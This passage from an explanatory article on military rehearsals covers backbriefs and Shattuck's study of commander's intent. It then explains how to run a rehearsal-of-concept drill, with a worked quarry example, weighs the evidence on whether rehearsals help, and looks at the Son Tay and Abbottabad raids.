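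This may be partly because people answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. An officer may likewise know how to request engineers, and have done it often, but be unable to say how the engineers will reach the roadblock, who will protect them while they work, or how long the job will take.

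These experiments used household objects, though, and participants overestimated their understanding less when the subject was a set of facts, the plot of a film or a procedure such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) draws a similar contrast with recalling a film or making an international phone call. A military plan is partly a procedure, so a subordinate who just recites the sequence may discover very little. A backbrief should work better when he has to explain how each event makes the next one possible. The commander learns almost nothing from hearing "We clear the roadblock at three", but asking "What has to happen before the engineers can start?" may reveal that the plan has no escort for them.

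The same 2026 work suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can look up. An officer with the order in his pocket could easily make this mistake, which is a reason to ask him to brief without reading from it.

Finding a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues reported in 2013 that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments and reported in 2021 that people rated their own understanding lower afterward, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A subordinate who struggles to explain the engineers' escort may feel embarrassed and still leave the plan unchanged, so the commander should set a time to hear the corrected version.

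### When the backbrief is the only rehearsal

Backbriefs need fewer resources than any other kind of rehearsal and may be the only option for a unit short of time. *Types of Rehearsals* reported in 1991 that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal. (A task force is a battalion that has exchanged some companies with other units, for example to mix tanks and infantry.) The newsletter called relying on backbriefs alone unfortunate, because a backbrief reveals fewer problems than a rehearsal in which people physically act out the plan.

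The figure is only a rough indication because it has no stated sample size or period, and no explanation of how the trainers counted. It is also unclear how many of these units had time for anything better, or whether they fought worse than the others.

The habit seems to have lasted. An undated article reposted by Magzter says trainers at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin told units for years that they had given a good backbrief but had not rehearsed. The writer had brought a unit there as its fire support coordinator, the officer who fits artillery fire to the rest of the plan. He was determined to avoid that criticism, then realized he didn't really know the difference between a backbrief and a rehearsal. He later became a senior trainer there and watched other coordinators struggle with the same distinction.

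The difference matters most for timing. In a backbrief, each leader in turn explains their whole plan to the commander. To notice that a battalion will reach the roadblock too early, someone has to remember the engineers' time while listening to the next leader.

When a full walk-through follows a confirmation brief or backbrief, it may not reveal a misunderstanding that the commander missed in the earlier brief. Fawley notes that leaders at the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment's rehearsals generally save time by not repeating what those briefs covered, apart from the location and composition of forces.

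### Shattuck's test of what happens off the plan

Subordinates can explain a plan correctly and still do something their commander doesn't want when the plan fails. In military command, as in air traffic control and nuclear power plants, a distant supervisor writes plans for people at the scene. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, observe that such plans are often inadequate for unexpected local conditions, so the people at the scene must adapt them based on their understanding of the supervisor's intent.

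Lawrence Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested how well Army officers do this. He studied four active-duty battalions: two tank, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, taken from a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

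After reading all the orders, an investigator wrote two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck considered the statements of intent sufficient to guide the company commanders in both cases.

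Each battalion commander first described what he would expect every company commander to do. The company commanders then gave their own answers, and the battalion commander judged whether these matched his intent. With 16 company commanders and two reports each, there were 32 episodes.

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Judged a match, and Shattuck agreed | 11 |
| Judged a match, but the company commander had misread the situation and got there by coincidence | 3 |
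| Judged a match, but the two decisions were substantially different | 3 |
| Judged not to match | 15 |

The battalion commanders therefore accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Under Shattuck's stricter scoring, only 11 matched, or 34%. In the three episodes where the decisions differed, the battalion commanders had been satisfied that their subordinates were "thinking along the right lines".

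The company commanders who matched their commander's intent first established where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. The others generally did not mention the intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when a nearby event threatened the battalion's aim, and a few refused to act until they had more information. One decided to move his company without enough time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way.

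In some cases the two commanders disagreed about what a military term such as "delay" meant. A good backbrief could have revealed this, as one did with the misreading of "screen" in the example above.

The results show that a commander who has heard a subordinate's plan may still disagree with the subordinate about what to do when the plan no longer applies. All 16 company commanders had briefed their plans back after a week's work, which is far more preparation than most operations allow. The battalion commanders also knew that the research was about intent, so they had good reason to explain theirs carefully. The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Shattuck found no link between that time and their success, though a group of 16 is too small to rule one out.

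The study cannot show whether the backbriefs helped, because every company commander gave one. Without them, fewer than 11 of the 32 responses might have matched, or the number might have been the same. To test this, Shattuck would have needed a similar group that planned for a week and faced the same reports but gave no backbriefs.

The percentages are also imprecise. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the plausible range around 34% would be about 20% to 52%. They were not independent, since each battalion commander wrote one order and judged eight responses to it. A mismatch also isn't necessarily a tactical mistake, because Shattuck measured agreement with the battalion commander, who could have been wrong about the best response.

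Still, it makes sense that an ordinary backbrief would leave this weakness. The subordinate describes what he will do if things go as planned and the commander corrects his description, so neither has much occasion to mention what matters most if the plan fails. The order may not make this clear either, because two commanders can issue identical statements of intent with quite different limits and priorities in mind.

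### Asking for the plan after it fails

The remedy is to add a question to the backbrief. After the subordinate has explained the plan, the commander asks the subordinate to imagine that it has failed at a particular point and say what he or she would do next. A good question gives a time, a place and a specific failure. "What if things go wrong?" is too vague, since anyone can answer that they would adapt.

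The commander can usefully draw these questions from the list of key assumptions, especially those for which the staff has no branch plan. The commander should also ask about unexpected success, as Shattuck did. A battalion that takes its objective three hours early can do harm by stopping to wait, or by advancing into an area that friendly artillery is about to shell.

Shattuck turned his study into a training exercise. The unit's executive officer, who is second in command, reads the commander's order and the subordinates' orders and writes three to five surprise reports. The commander reasons aloud on video about what he would expect each subordinate to do. The subordinates record their own answers separately, and then everyone watches the recordings together. The executive officer points out differences in their reasons as well as their actions, which should expose agreement that is only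 coincidental, as happened in the study.

A commander with only ten minutes can do a smaller version by writing down his own answer before he hears the subordinate's. He should include who moves, where and when, so that he can't later accept a different action because it sounds sensible. If the answers differ, he may decide that the subordinate's is better, or realize that he left what he cared about most out of his statement of intent.

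There is some evidence that such conversations help. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested "what if" discussions with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team's leader talked through one tactical and one social scenario with the subordinates for 45 to 75 minutes, changing the details and asking what they would do and why. Afterwards the subordinates' questionnaire answers were significantly closer to their leader's than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

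The researchers had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice or simply from spending time together. They also didn't test whether the soldiers would make better decisions in an operation. But the discussion was about the kind of judgement that failed in Shattuck's study, and it took each team only about an hour.

While developing the exercise, Orvis and colleagues also found that many commanders made the mistake of asking one "what if" question after another without stopping to discuss why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. Discussing one answer that doesn't fit is probably more useful than rushing through six.

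The brigade commander might ask the commander of the battalion in the hills north of Route South Dakota what she would do if, at three in the morning, fog had covered both observation posts and the convoy was already on the road. If she answers that she would send patrols forward to watch the tracks and warn him that the reserve will have less time, she understands what the screen is for. If she says she would pull everyone back to the ridge to fight, they still need to discuss the screen's purpose.

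## Running a rehearsal-of-concept drill

Unlike a backbrief, a ROC drill lets a leader who needs something from a neighbouring unit ask its commander in person.

Birch and Kirby report in *ROC Drills* that Australian Army units ran the drill inconsistently and often underused it. The two officers, who worked at the Army's Combat Training Centre, wrote out the steps because Australian doctrine gave so little detail. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual, since superseded, has a fuller procedure. Fawley's April 2025 account describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment adapts the drill when time is short. Most of this advice comes from experience, not experiments. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has a short, unpolished video demonstration of a drill.

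### What has to be ready

Subordinate units must finish their plans and issue their orders before the drill. A leader who arrives without a plan has to make one up at the model, and the others will then coordinate with a plan that may change an hour later.

The headquarters also needs a synchronisation matrix, a table with units down one side and times along the top, showing what each unit should be doing at each moment. A second document, the decision support template, marks the points at which the commander will have to choose and the conditions for each choice. The director of the drill works from both documents.

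Before the drill, each subordinate unit sends in a copy of its order and its map markings. The staff overlays the markings, which can reveal conflicts such as two companies planning to use the same barn. Turner (2002), in *Appendix J and K to Marine Corps Warfighting Publication 5-1*, suggests that each unit send someone early to put its markings on the model. Turner, a Marine major, wrote the appendices as a student because he thought the Marine Corps planning manual had too little about rehearsals.

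Finding time for the drill is harder. By a common rule, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. Turner wants the headquarters to fit its rehearsals into its own third, but in his sample timeline the rehearsal comes much later. A regiment receives a mission at 4 p.m. and attacks at 4 a.m. It has issued its order and heard the confirmation briefs by 8 p.m., a third of the way through. It doesn't rehearse, by radio, until 1:30 to 2 a.m., because the battalions need the evening to make the plans they will rehearse. A headquarters can at least put the time of the drill in its order and keep the drill short.

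Ideally, the smaller units rehearse first. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* notes that a top-down sequence is easier to schedule, but leaders portray their actions more accurately if they have already rehearsed them. A company that has walked a similar distance with full loads can give a measured time at the brigade's drill instead of an estimate.

### The model and the alternatives to it

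Most units use a terrain model. Turner recommends a scale of at least 12 inches to the kilometre, so a 20-kilometre stretch of Route South Dakota would be 20 feet long. The builders put stakes at the four corners and pegs at equal distances along the edges, then stretch string between the pegs to make a grid. On a large model each square stands for two kilometres, which leaves room for people to walk without tripping. The model should cover the whole area the unit can affect. If it shows only the objective, the leaders of the artillery and the reserve won't be able to point out their positions on it.

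As with a backbrief, the best site overlooks the real ground, but it should be hidden from the enemy. The model should face the same way as the ground it represents. The site should also be quiet so that participants can hear each other over generators and vehicles. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* treats their not hearing each other as a greater problem than the enemy hearing them.

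Units without the time or space for a model can rehearse in other ways:

| Method | Time | People | Risk to secrecy | Understanding gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dress | The most | Every soldier and vehicle in the operation | High, because large movements attract attention | The most detailed; soldiers practise their own parts |
| Reduced force | Less than full dress | Key leaders, on the real ground or similar ground | Lower, but with about as many radio messages | Leaders see the distances for themselves |
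| Terrain model | Mostly spent building the model | Leaders, and as many of their subordinates as fit around it | The enemy may notice the gathering or find the model | Leaders see where units are in relation to each other |
| Sketch map | Less than a model, more than a map | Leaders who can see the sketch | Much the same as for a model | Positions and sequence, without the shape of the ground |
| Map | Very little to set up | A small group | The enemy may notice the gathering | Positions and sequence, at a small scale |
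| Radio | Short if the unit has practised, long if not | Many headquarters at once, each at its own post | The enemy may listen to the extra traffic | Who calls whom, and whether the radios work |

The table lists the methods from most preparation to least, but the risk to secrecy does not fall steadily in the same order. A radio rehearsal doesn't require people to gather in one place, but it may reveal the plan to anyone listening. To reduce this risk, units can use different frequencies from those planned for the operation, or telephone lines, though telephone lines leave the radios untested. It is best to practise the method with everyone in one room before trying it from separate posts.

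The American sources disagree about using one terrain model for several levels of command at once. The newsletter chapter recommends it, while the U.S. Army's manual warns that it is difficult because builders design each model for one level. Both can be right, because a large model has room for the commanders from two levels down whom Birch and Kirby would like to include, but a brigade's model may show a platoon's whole task in an area the size of a dinner plate.

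The U.S. Army's manual also describes a digital terrain model, made by laying aerial images over height data. A unit can use it inside a tent and send copies to the other headquarters. But if the unit puts the model on a network, an enemy who breaks in can study it.

Before the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment deploys, everyone gathers at a very large terrain board. Once the regiment is in contact with the enemy, Fawley says, the drill may take place in a garage or a dry riverbed, around a big map or a small model. Only the commanders, the operations officer, the intelligence section and the officer who coordinates artillery fire then need to attend.

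### Who does what

The commander decides which events to rehearse and which enemy action to rehearse against. During the drill he mostly asks questions and makes the decisions he would have to make in the operation. He should leave the details of how a company does its job to the company commander.

The director keeps the drill moving by calling the roll, announcing the time, bringing in each speaker and stopping people who go on too long. At the roll call he also checks that every unit in the plan has arrived or is on its way, since there is little point in rehearsing with engineers who are still attached to another brigade.

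The director is usually the executive officer or chief of staff. Turner argues against giving the job to the operations officer, who is often forward with the commander during the operation while the executive officer runs the command post and has to coordinate the units. An executive officer who has not directed the drill may miss small dependencies between units. Fawley's regiment gives the operations officer a larger part, which includes explaining the rules and recommending a choice to the commander at each decision point.

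The intelligence officer speaks for the enemy, normally following the enemy's most likely course of action. Birch and Kirby also let the commander ask for parts of the most dangerous one.

The recorder, usually from the operations section, writes down every mismatch, who agreed to fix it and how. Somebody should also watch the timeline. Birch and Kirby give this job to the officer who leads fire support, who tells the director whenever the timings and planned fires do not match. This is sensible because timing mistakes are especially dangerous when one unit is shelling ground that another is about to enter.

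### Writing the script

The script has an agenda, which lists the events, and a response sequence, which is the order in which people speak. The sequence might run from the front of the formation to the rear, or begin with the unit that has the main task. Fawley's regiment bases the order on how a fight unfolds. After the enemy acts, the unit that would see it speaks first, followed by artillery and aircraft, then protective measures such as obstacles and jamming, and finally the ground commander who has to deal with whatever is left. Anyone with no part in that event stays silent.

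Units seldom have time to rehearse everything. *Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix to the same Army newsletter as the chapter on rehearsal types, allows a brigade about an hour and a half to two hours. It recommends rehearsing the most important event first, even if it is out of sequence, in case time runs out. To find that event, the staff can work backwards from the end of the operation and ask at each point what had to happen just before. Events that need several units in the same place deserve the most time, because a unit working alone can work through its own part later.

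Suppose an armed group holds a quarry overlooking Route South Dakota. An infantry company must take the quarry, engineers must clear a roadblock by three in the morning, and the convoy must get through by four. If the brigade has time to rehearse only one event, it should rehearse the attack on the quarry, because the engineers and the convoy cannot do their work under fire.

The director also sets the speed. In an example from the U.S. Army's manual, ten minutes of rehearsal stand for one hour of the operation. The brigade wants to cover midnight to 4 a.m., so at that rate the main plan would take 40 minutes, leaving time for an introduction and a branch plan. But 15 minutes of the operation would pass in two and a half minutes, and people could easily miss a short gap. The director should slow down for the attack and go through it in steps of five or ten minutes.

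Before the first event, the operations officer reads out the mission and the commander reads out his intent. Fawley's commanders then walk across the model and describe how they expect the fight to go, including the main risks. Fawley says many commanders waste this moment on motivating the troops or passing on miscellaneous notes.

### One turn

The plan is for the operation against the quarry to begin at H-hour, which is one in the morning. H+30 is 30 minutes later. The artillery will fire on the quarry from H-hour until H+30 to keep the defenders' heads down while the infantry approaches. The company will leave a wood at H+10 and move to a stone wall a safe distance from the shellfire. From there it will assault the quarry under cover of its own machine guns.

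The intelligence officer has placed the enemy's markers, which show a platoon in the quarry and a truck with a heavy machine gun in a village to the north. The friendly markers are in place too. The director begins the turn by stating the time and the situation: "It is H+10. The guns have been firing on the quarry for ten minutes, and the company is at the edge of the wood."

The intelligence officer answers as the enemy commander. "My sentry hears men leaving the wood. I call for the truck from the village, which will reach me in half an hour." He slides the truck's marker down the track.

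The commander of the battalion screening the hills says her northern post will see the truck and report it on the brigade's radio channel. The artillery officer says he is firing on the quarry and will stop at H+30. Then the company commander walks his marker across the model and says, "I leave the wood now and go round by the track, because the field is too wet to cross with our loads. I need 35 minutes to reach the wall, and I need the guns on the quarry until I'm there."

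The artillery officer, who is also watching the timeline, works out that the company will reach the wall at H+45, 15 minutes after his guns stop firing. The enemy's truck will arrive at H+40, while the company is still on the open track.

Both officers had read the order correctly. The artillery officer had taken a 20-minute approach time from the brigade's synchronisation matrix, which assumed that the infantry would go straight across the field. The company commander had looked at the field that afternoon and chosen the track instead. Each could have given the brigade commander a good backbrief without revealing the conflict.

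On their turn, each leader should say where the unit goes, what it does there and why, what event starts the action, how long it takes, and what the unit needs from others. The last item is easy to leave out. If the company commander had said only that he would be at the wall at H+45, the artillery officer might not have noticed that this concerned him.

Turner advises leaders to settle a "show stopping" issue on the spot and leave small ones for the end. The gap at the quarry could get people killed, and the two people involved are both present, so they should fix it before the next turn. If a map reference in the order has two digits swapped, the recorder can note it without interrupting anyone.

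### Replacing the clock with a trigger

The simplest repair is to have the guns fire until H+45. The commander tests it by asking what happens if the company is late. Suppose the company leaves the wood 20 minutes behind schedule, at H+30. It then reaches the wall at H+65. Under the original plan, the guns would stop just as the company set off, and it would be uncovered for the whole 35 minutes. In general, if the company is *d* minutes late,

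gap = (10 + *d* + 35) − 30 = 15 + *d* minutes.

Firing until H+45 removes the 15-minute gap but not the delay *d*, so a company that was 20 minutes late would still have no covering fire for 20 minutes. Any fixed end time has this fault, because the artillery would stop on schedule whether or not the condition of the track had delayed the infantry.

A better fix is to keep the guns firing until the company commander radios that he has reached the wall. If he is late, the fire lasts longer. *Rehearsal Scripts* has a similar trigger in its worked example, where the signal to fire on a target is a battalion's arrival at a marked passage through the enemy's obstacles rather than a set time.

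The new trigger creates an ammunition problem, because the battery has brought only enough shells for 30 minutes. If it starts at H-hour and waits for the call, it will fire for 45 minutes when the company is on time and for 65 minutes when the company is 20 minutes late. So the leaders also tie the start of firing to the company's movement. For the first five minutes the track runs behind trees, and the company can manage without the guns. If the guns start when the company commander reports reaching the end of the trees, 30 minutes of track remain and the shells just last, however late the company leaves the wood.

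The assumption stops being true if the company halts on the open track, so the artillery officer promises to warn the company commander when he has ten minutes of fire left. The brigade commander has to accept that the defenders will no longer be under fire from H-hour, though he might prefer to bring up more shells.

Because the call can fail, *Rehearsal Scripts* has the participants name a main and a backup observer, and a main and a backup radio channel, for each target. The company should also stay behind the wall until the shelling has stopped, so that if nobody can get through on the radio, it loses time but does not walk into its own artillery fire.

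The director should then take everyone back to H+10 and run the turn again with the new triggers. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the leaders all understand the fix the same way. Some actions must still happen at set times. For example, aircraft can circle only as long as their fuel lasts, so their controller needs to say when they must leave.

### Rehearsing a branch plan

The U.S. Army's procedure is to rehearse the main plan to its end and then go back to a decision point. The director puts the markers where they would have been at that point and states the conditions for changing the plan. Everyone assumes those conditions have been met and rehearses the operation from there to the end. Birch and Kirby recommend recording the situation before starting a branch so that the leaders can return to it quickly; a photograph of the model would be enough.

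The brigade's branch plan sends the convoy down the ford road if the engineers have not approved the bridge by midnight. To rehearse it, the director can move the markers back to their midnight positions and say, "There is no approval for the bridge." He should use the exact condition from the plan, because if he says that the bridge looks doubtful, the leaders may spend ten minutes discussing whether to wait.

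The brigade engineer speaks first because he is responsible for reporting on the bridge. The brigade commander orders the change. The convoy leader moves his lorries to the ford road and says that they will fill it from half past two until quarter past three. The commander of the reserve then puts his own marker on the same road, which is one vehicle wide and is his route north if the screening battalion reports an attack.

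They agree that if the brigade uses the branch, the reserve will cross the ford by quarter past two and wait on the far side. The recorder adds this to the branch plan. In the main plan the lorries use the bridge, so the leaders could have rehearsed that plan several times without finding the mismatch.

If there is time to rehearse only one branch, the commander should probably choose one that depends on a doubtful key assumption and requires several units to move. A branch that changes what one platoon does can wait for the company's own rehearsal.

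### Closing the drill

At the end the recorder reads out the agreed changes and the problems that remain. The log from this drill might look like this:

| When | Units | Mismatch | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H+30 to H+45 | Artillery, infantry | The guns stop 15 minutes before the company reaches the wall | Start when the company reports the end of the trees; stop on its call from the wall | Agreed |
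| From H+45 | Infantry, medics | Ambulances cannot pass the roadblock until three o'clock | Engineers look for a way round it and report by eight in the evening | Open |
| Branch, 2:30 to 3:15 | Convoy, reserve | Both need the ford road | The reserve crosses by 2:15 | Agreed |

The commander settles what he can while everyone is present, because reaching the same people later by radio is slower and less reliable. When a proposed change to the plan depends on information nobody has yet, Birch and Kirby have the staff note the change and set a time for getting the information.

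Changes to the plan count as orders as soon as the commander approves them, but the staff should soon send them out in writing as well. The recorder tells the leaders when to expect the written version. Someone also has to inform absent units, including neighbours outside the brigade's command. Before the group leaves, it clears away the model so that the enemy can't learn the plan from it.

If the drill goes badly and there is time, the commander can repeat it. Each repetition should be harder than the last. But repeating the drill takes time that subordinates need for their own preparations.

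### How a drill goes wrong

**The drill becomes a briefing.** Leaders take turns reciting their whole plans to the commander, and nobody moves the markers. People with nothing to add report "no change". The artillery officer says he stops firing at H+30. Twenty minutes later in the drill, the company commander says he arrives at H+45, and nobody notices the 15-minute gap.

Fawley's way to prevent this is to have an assistant operations officer set out all the friendly units at the start, so the commanders don't each begin with a speech about their own positions. They then stand at the model and join in only when the action reaches them. In the regiment's best drills, he writes, they coordinated with each other on the map with little prompting. A commander can also turn the drill into a briefing by doing most of the talking. He can check for this by noticing who spoke last and to whom.

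**The staff rewrites the plan on the model.** The log fills with new tasks and routes instead of times and triggers. The battalion commanders wait while three staff officers crouch over the quarry on the model, and some commanders leave with the old plan and others with the new one.

The drill may have shown that the plan cannot work. Birch and Kirby advise that a plan needing radical changes probably has to go back to detailed planning, perhaps with another wargame. A commander who discovers this a few hours before the attack has no good choice. He can ask for a delay, switch to a branch the staff has already prepared, or accept the risk. Any of these is probably safer than a new plan that half the leaders have only overheard.

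**The enemy is passive.** The intelligence officer says where the enemy is and then has nothing more to do. Every friendly unit arrives on time and at full strength, and no leader has to say what he would do under fire. In the quarry example, the 15-minute gap would have seemed minor if the enemy had stayed put, but the machine-gun truck showed why it mattered.

The opposite mistake is to let the enemy win every exchange, which turns the drill into a wargame and stops the leaders from reaching the later events. Turner asks for an enemy who is "uncooperative, but not invincible". In *Rehearsal Scripts*, a battalion commander describes his attack and then says how his unit will respond to problems such as artillery fire, obstacles, enemy aircraft and radio jamming. The intelligence officer can announce one or two of these without warning.

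**The support units are absent.** The director has to answer for the medics, the fuel lorry crews or the repair teams. Under U.S. Army procedure, he may speak for a missing staff section, but he can only repeat what is in the order. At the quarry, the order is for ambulances to collect the wounded. Only the medical officer knows that they will use the main road, and that the engineers won't open it until three o'clock. A soldier wounded at quarter to two could wait an hour and a quarter for an ambulance.

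Support officers have their own work to do before an operation and can't easily spare two hours at a model. *Rehearsal Scripts* suggests holding the brigade's supply and medical rehearsal straight after the main one, since many of the same people are already there, and allowing an hour to an hour and a half. If that is too long, the director can bring in the medical and supply officers only for the events that concern them. For the attack on the quarry, for example, the director would ask the medical officer at H+45 how the first casualty gets out.

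## What rehearsals caught and missed in training and in operations

In US Army exercises in the late 1990s, medical and supply officers routinely missed the main rehearsal because their brigade held a separate one for them, trainers reported in *Needs Emphasis Trends*. Combat commanders rarely came to the supply rehearsal, so they did not understand the supply plan, and the supply officers did not fully understand the attack. Ambulance crews often drove their routes for the first time under fire, with no working radios and no markings on their maps.

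The trainers also found that rehearsals were often too optimistic. In a typical rehearsal at the National Training Center, the whole company got through the enemy's obstacles without a casualty and reached an objective where every defender was already dead. The trainers recommended two run-throughs. In the first, everyone succeeds, so that each crew learns its part. In the second, the enemy does something different and the company takes losses.

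They saw some faults in battle that a rehearsal often corrects. Observers could not see their assigned targets, teams had the wrong target lists, and guns had set up too close to their targets to hit them. In each case, one person's part of the plan did not match another person's part or the ground.

These reports are good evidence that the faults exist and recur, but they don't show how common the faults are. The collection has one entry on rehearsals for the six months to March 1998 and 18 for the six months to September 1999. Seven of those 18 repeat earlier entries, and each entry is a trainer's complaint that may concern one unit or twenty. The collection also doesn't show whether units that rehearsed well went on to win.

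### Studies that compared rehearsals with results

Many trainers are sure that gaps in a rehearsal show up later in the operation. In *Brigade Rehearsals*, Barnes, Henne and Antal claim a "direct correlation" between the two and say that points people gloss over in rehearsal often cause the operation to fail. They give no figures. A trainer who has just watched an attack fail at a minefield will easily remember that the rehearsal skipped it, but may forget the skipped items that caused no trouble.

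Rosenberger writes in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3* that the centre's opposing force spends most of its available time preparing for battle rather than planning. Once the commander has issued his order, his subordinates take a ten-minute break and then come back to brief him on it. The force's success is weak evidence for the value of rehearsal, though, because it also fights one visiting brigade after another in a desert it knows very well, and would probably be hard to beat even if it rehearsed less.

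The same difficulty affects comparisons between visiting units, because good units tend to do many things well. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, a RAND report, found that battalion staffs had trouble making adequate plans and managing their preparations. If one staff does both badly, observers may blame its poor rehearsal for problems caused by its poor plan. *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance* also describes better results in units whose leaders had been in their jobs longer, and such leaders may well run better rehearsals.

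The most detailed comparison comes from an Army captain's thesis, *Company Team Survivability at the U.S. Army National Training Center* (Stoddard, 1998), which analysed 88 results from 25 companies in 28 mock battles. Soldiers at the centre fire lasers, and sensors register the hits. Stoddard scored each company by dividing the average survival time of its tanks and infantry vehicles by that of the longest-surviving company in the same battle. For example, a company whose vehicles lasted 103 minutes scored 0.90 because the best company's lasted 115.

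Trainers had judged whether each company's rehearsal met the Army's standard. Of the 63 companies that scored above 0.65, 31 had rehearsed to standard (49%), compared with 7 of the other 23 (30%). If rehearsal quality made no difference, a gap at least this large in rehearsal's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Stoddard made 28 such comparisons, so one or two would probably look meaningful by chance.

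The kind of rehearsal made almost no difference:

| Company's rehearsal | Company results | Scored above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 25 | 19 (76%) |
| On foot | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| On a map, by radio or as a backbrief | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| None | 12 | 8 (67%) |

This finding counts against the view of some trainers that a backbrief is a poor substitute for a proper walk-through. It doesn't disprove that view, because companies were not assigned a method at random and may have used backbriefs for simpler missions. Only 12 results come from companies that did not rehearse, too few to show whether rehearsing helps.

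Rehearsal seemed to matter most for attacking companies that had lost leaders. Some fought for more than 72% of the battle either without their commander or with fewer than half of their other leaders. Among these, companies that had rehearsed to standard scored 0.71 on average and the others scored 0.35. It makes sense that soldiers who have walked through an attack can continue it without anyone left to direct them. However, Stoddard found this pattern by using a program that searched the data for the most informative ways to divide the companies, and such a search can turn up patterns that are due to chance. One of his models also suggests that companies with better written orders survived less well, though probably not because the orders were better.

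A more basic problem with Stoddard's measure is that a company can avoid losing vehicles by staying out of the fight. The centre does not declare winners, so he could not compare rehearsals with victories. The trainers' ratings were also uneven. A trainer might mark down a competent map rehearsal because the company had missed a chance to rehearse in its vehicles.

Local security, such as keeping a soldier at the machine gun of every vehicle, predicted survival better than any other preparation task. A sergeant who trained platoons at the centre told Stoddard that disciplined units keep up their security from the first day, and that their discipline is why they survive most of their battles. Discipline could also explain the result for rehearsals.

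An experiment would get around this by having some units rehearse more than they otherwise would. Vowels, Scroggins and colleagues (2017) came fairly close in *Defensive Operations in a Decisive Action Training Environment*. At the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, which mostly trains light infantry, they gave leaders in four brigades a pocket guide to defending a position, which included an instruction to rehearse the plan. They then compared these brigades with the previous four, using 472 checklists that trainers had filled in.

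The guide made no significant difference. Units that already had written procedures for defence did better on most of the important tasks, and so did units that had held a field exercise in the past year. Vowels and colleagues did not assign the procedures or exercises, so well-run units may have been more likely to have them. Active-duty units also accounted for 67% of the checklists in the first group of brigades and 51% in the group with the guide. This difference could have hidden a small benefit from the guide. The trial tested whether a card telling people to rehearse improves a defence, and some leaders may not have followed the card.

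The largest gains on record come from one trainer's observation of one brigade. Major Jeffrey Barta describes them in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Decisive Action Training Environment at the National Training Center, Volume IV* (2016). After a full-dress rehearsal, in which every unit moved its vehicles over a reduced version of the battlefield, the brigade processed requests for artillery fire nearly 12 minutes faster on average and got through an obstacle more than an hour sooner. But the brigade had already been practising for days and would probably have become faster anyway.

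Such rehearsals are rare. Barta counted seven at brigade level in ten exercises, and the division headquarters had ordered six of them because the brigades were about to attack with live ammunition. Three captains argue in another chapter that a bad rehearsal can be worse than none. Battalions often hold theirs after dark because they ran out of time during the day, and leaders who cannot see the model may leave understanding the plan less well than before.

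The training centres provide good evidence about how rehearsals go wrong but weak evidence about how much a good one helps. Participants and journalists have described two famous raids in enough detail to show which problems the rehearsals caught, although these two cases cannot establish how much a good rehearsal helps.

### Son Tay

On the night of 20 November 1970, American helicopters flew 56 soldiers to a prison camp at Son Tay, about 23 miles west of Hanoi, to free American prisoners. The soldiers had trained since September at an air base in Florida, using posts and cloth as a full-size mock-up of the camp. They rehearsed the assault about 170 times, according to most accounts.

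By practising with real weapons in the dark, the soldiers found problems they would have missed in a discussion. They shot so poorly at night that they bought a commercial gunsight that the Army did not issue. They flew in three groups, and each group also practised doing another's work in case part of the force failed to arrive.

The raiders soon needed their alternative plan. The helicopter with the largest group, 22 men under Colonel Arthur Simons, landed by mistake at another walled compound about 400 metres to the south, which American maps labelled a secondary school. There the group fought soldiers they had not expected. At the prison, Lieutenant Colonel Elliott Sydnor saw that Simons's group was missing and ordered the alternative plan, and his men took over the missing group's tasks. The helicopter returned for Simons and his men, who reached the prison about ten minutes late. The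 whole force left in under half an hour with two minor injuries.

The cells were empty. North Vietnam had moved the prisoners on 14 July, about two months before the soldiers began to rehearse.

More rehearsals could not have revealed that the prisoners had left Son Tay, because every rehearsal in Florida assumed they were in their cells. Rehearsing could show whether the soldiers could get from the helicopter to the cells quickly enough, but finding out whether the cells were occupied required information from Son Tay. The planners tried to get it. Benjamin Schemmer, a journalist who reconstructed the operation in *The Raid* (1976), describes a series of low-flying reconnaissance drones that failed to get the photographs they needed. He also reports that in the last days before the raid, intelligence officers received word that the prisoners had gone. The evidence was mixed, and senior officials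 decided that the chance of freeing the prisoners was still worth taking.

The rehearsals helped with the wrong landing because the planners had asked what the others would do if one helicopter was missing. Their answer worked whatever the cause, so nobody had to predict that a pilot would confuse a school with a prison. This is a good reason to rehearse the loss of each important part of a force, even when the staff can't think how it would happen.

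### The compound in Abbottabad

In April 2011, a team of Navy SEALs (American naval commandos) rehearsed a raid on a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden was living. They practised on a replica in North Carolina and then in Nevada. The plan was for one helicopter to hover over the yard while its men slid down ropes. A second would drop a few people outside the walls and then hover over the roof.

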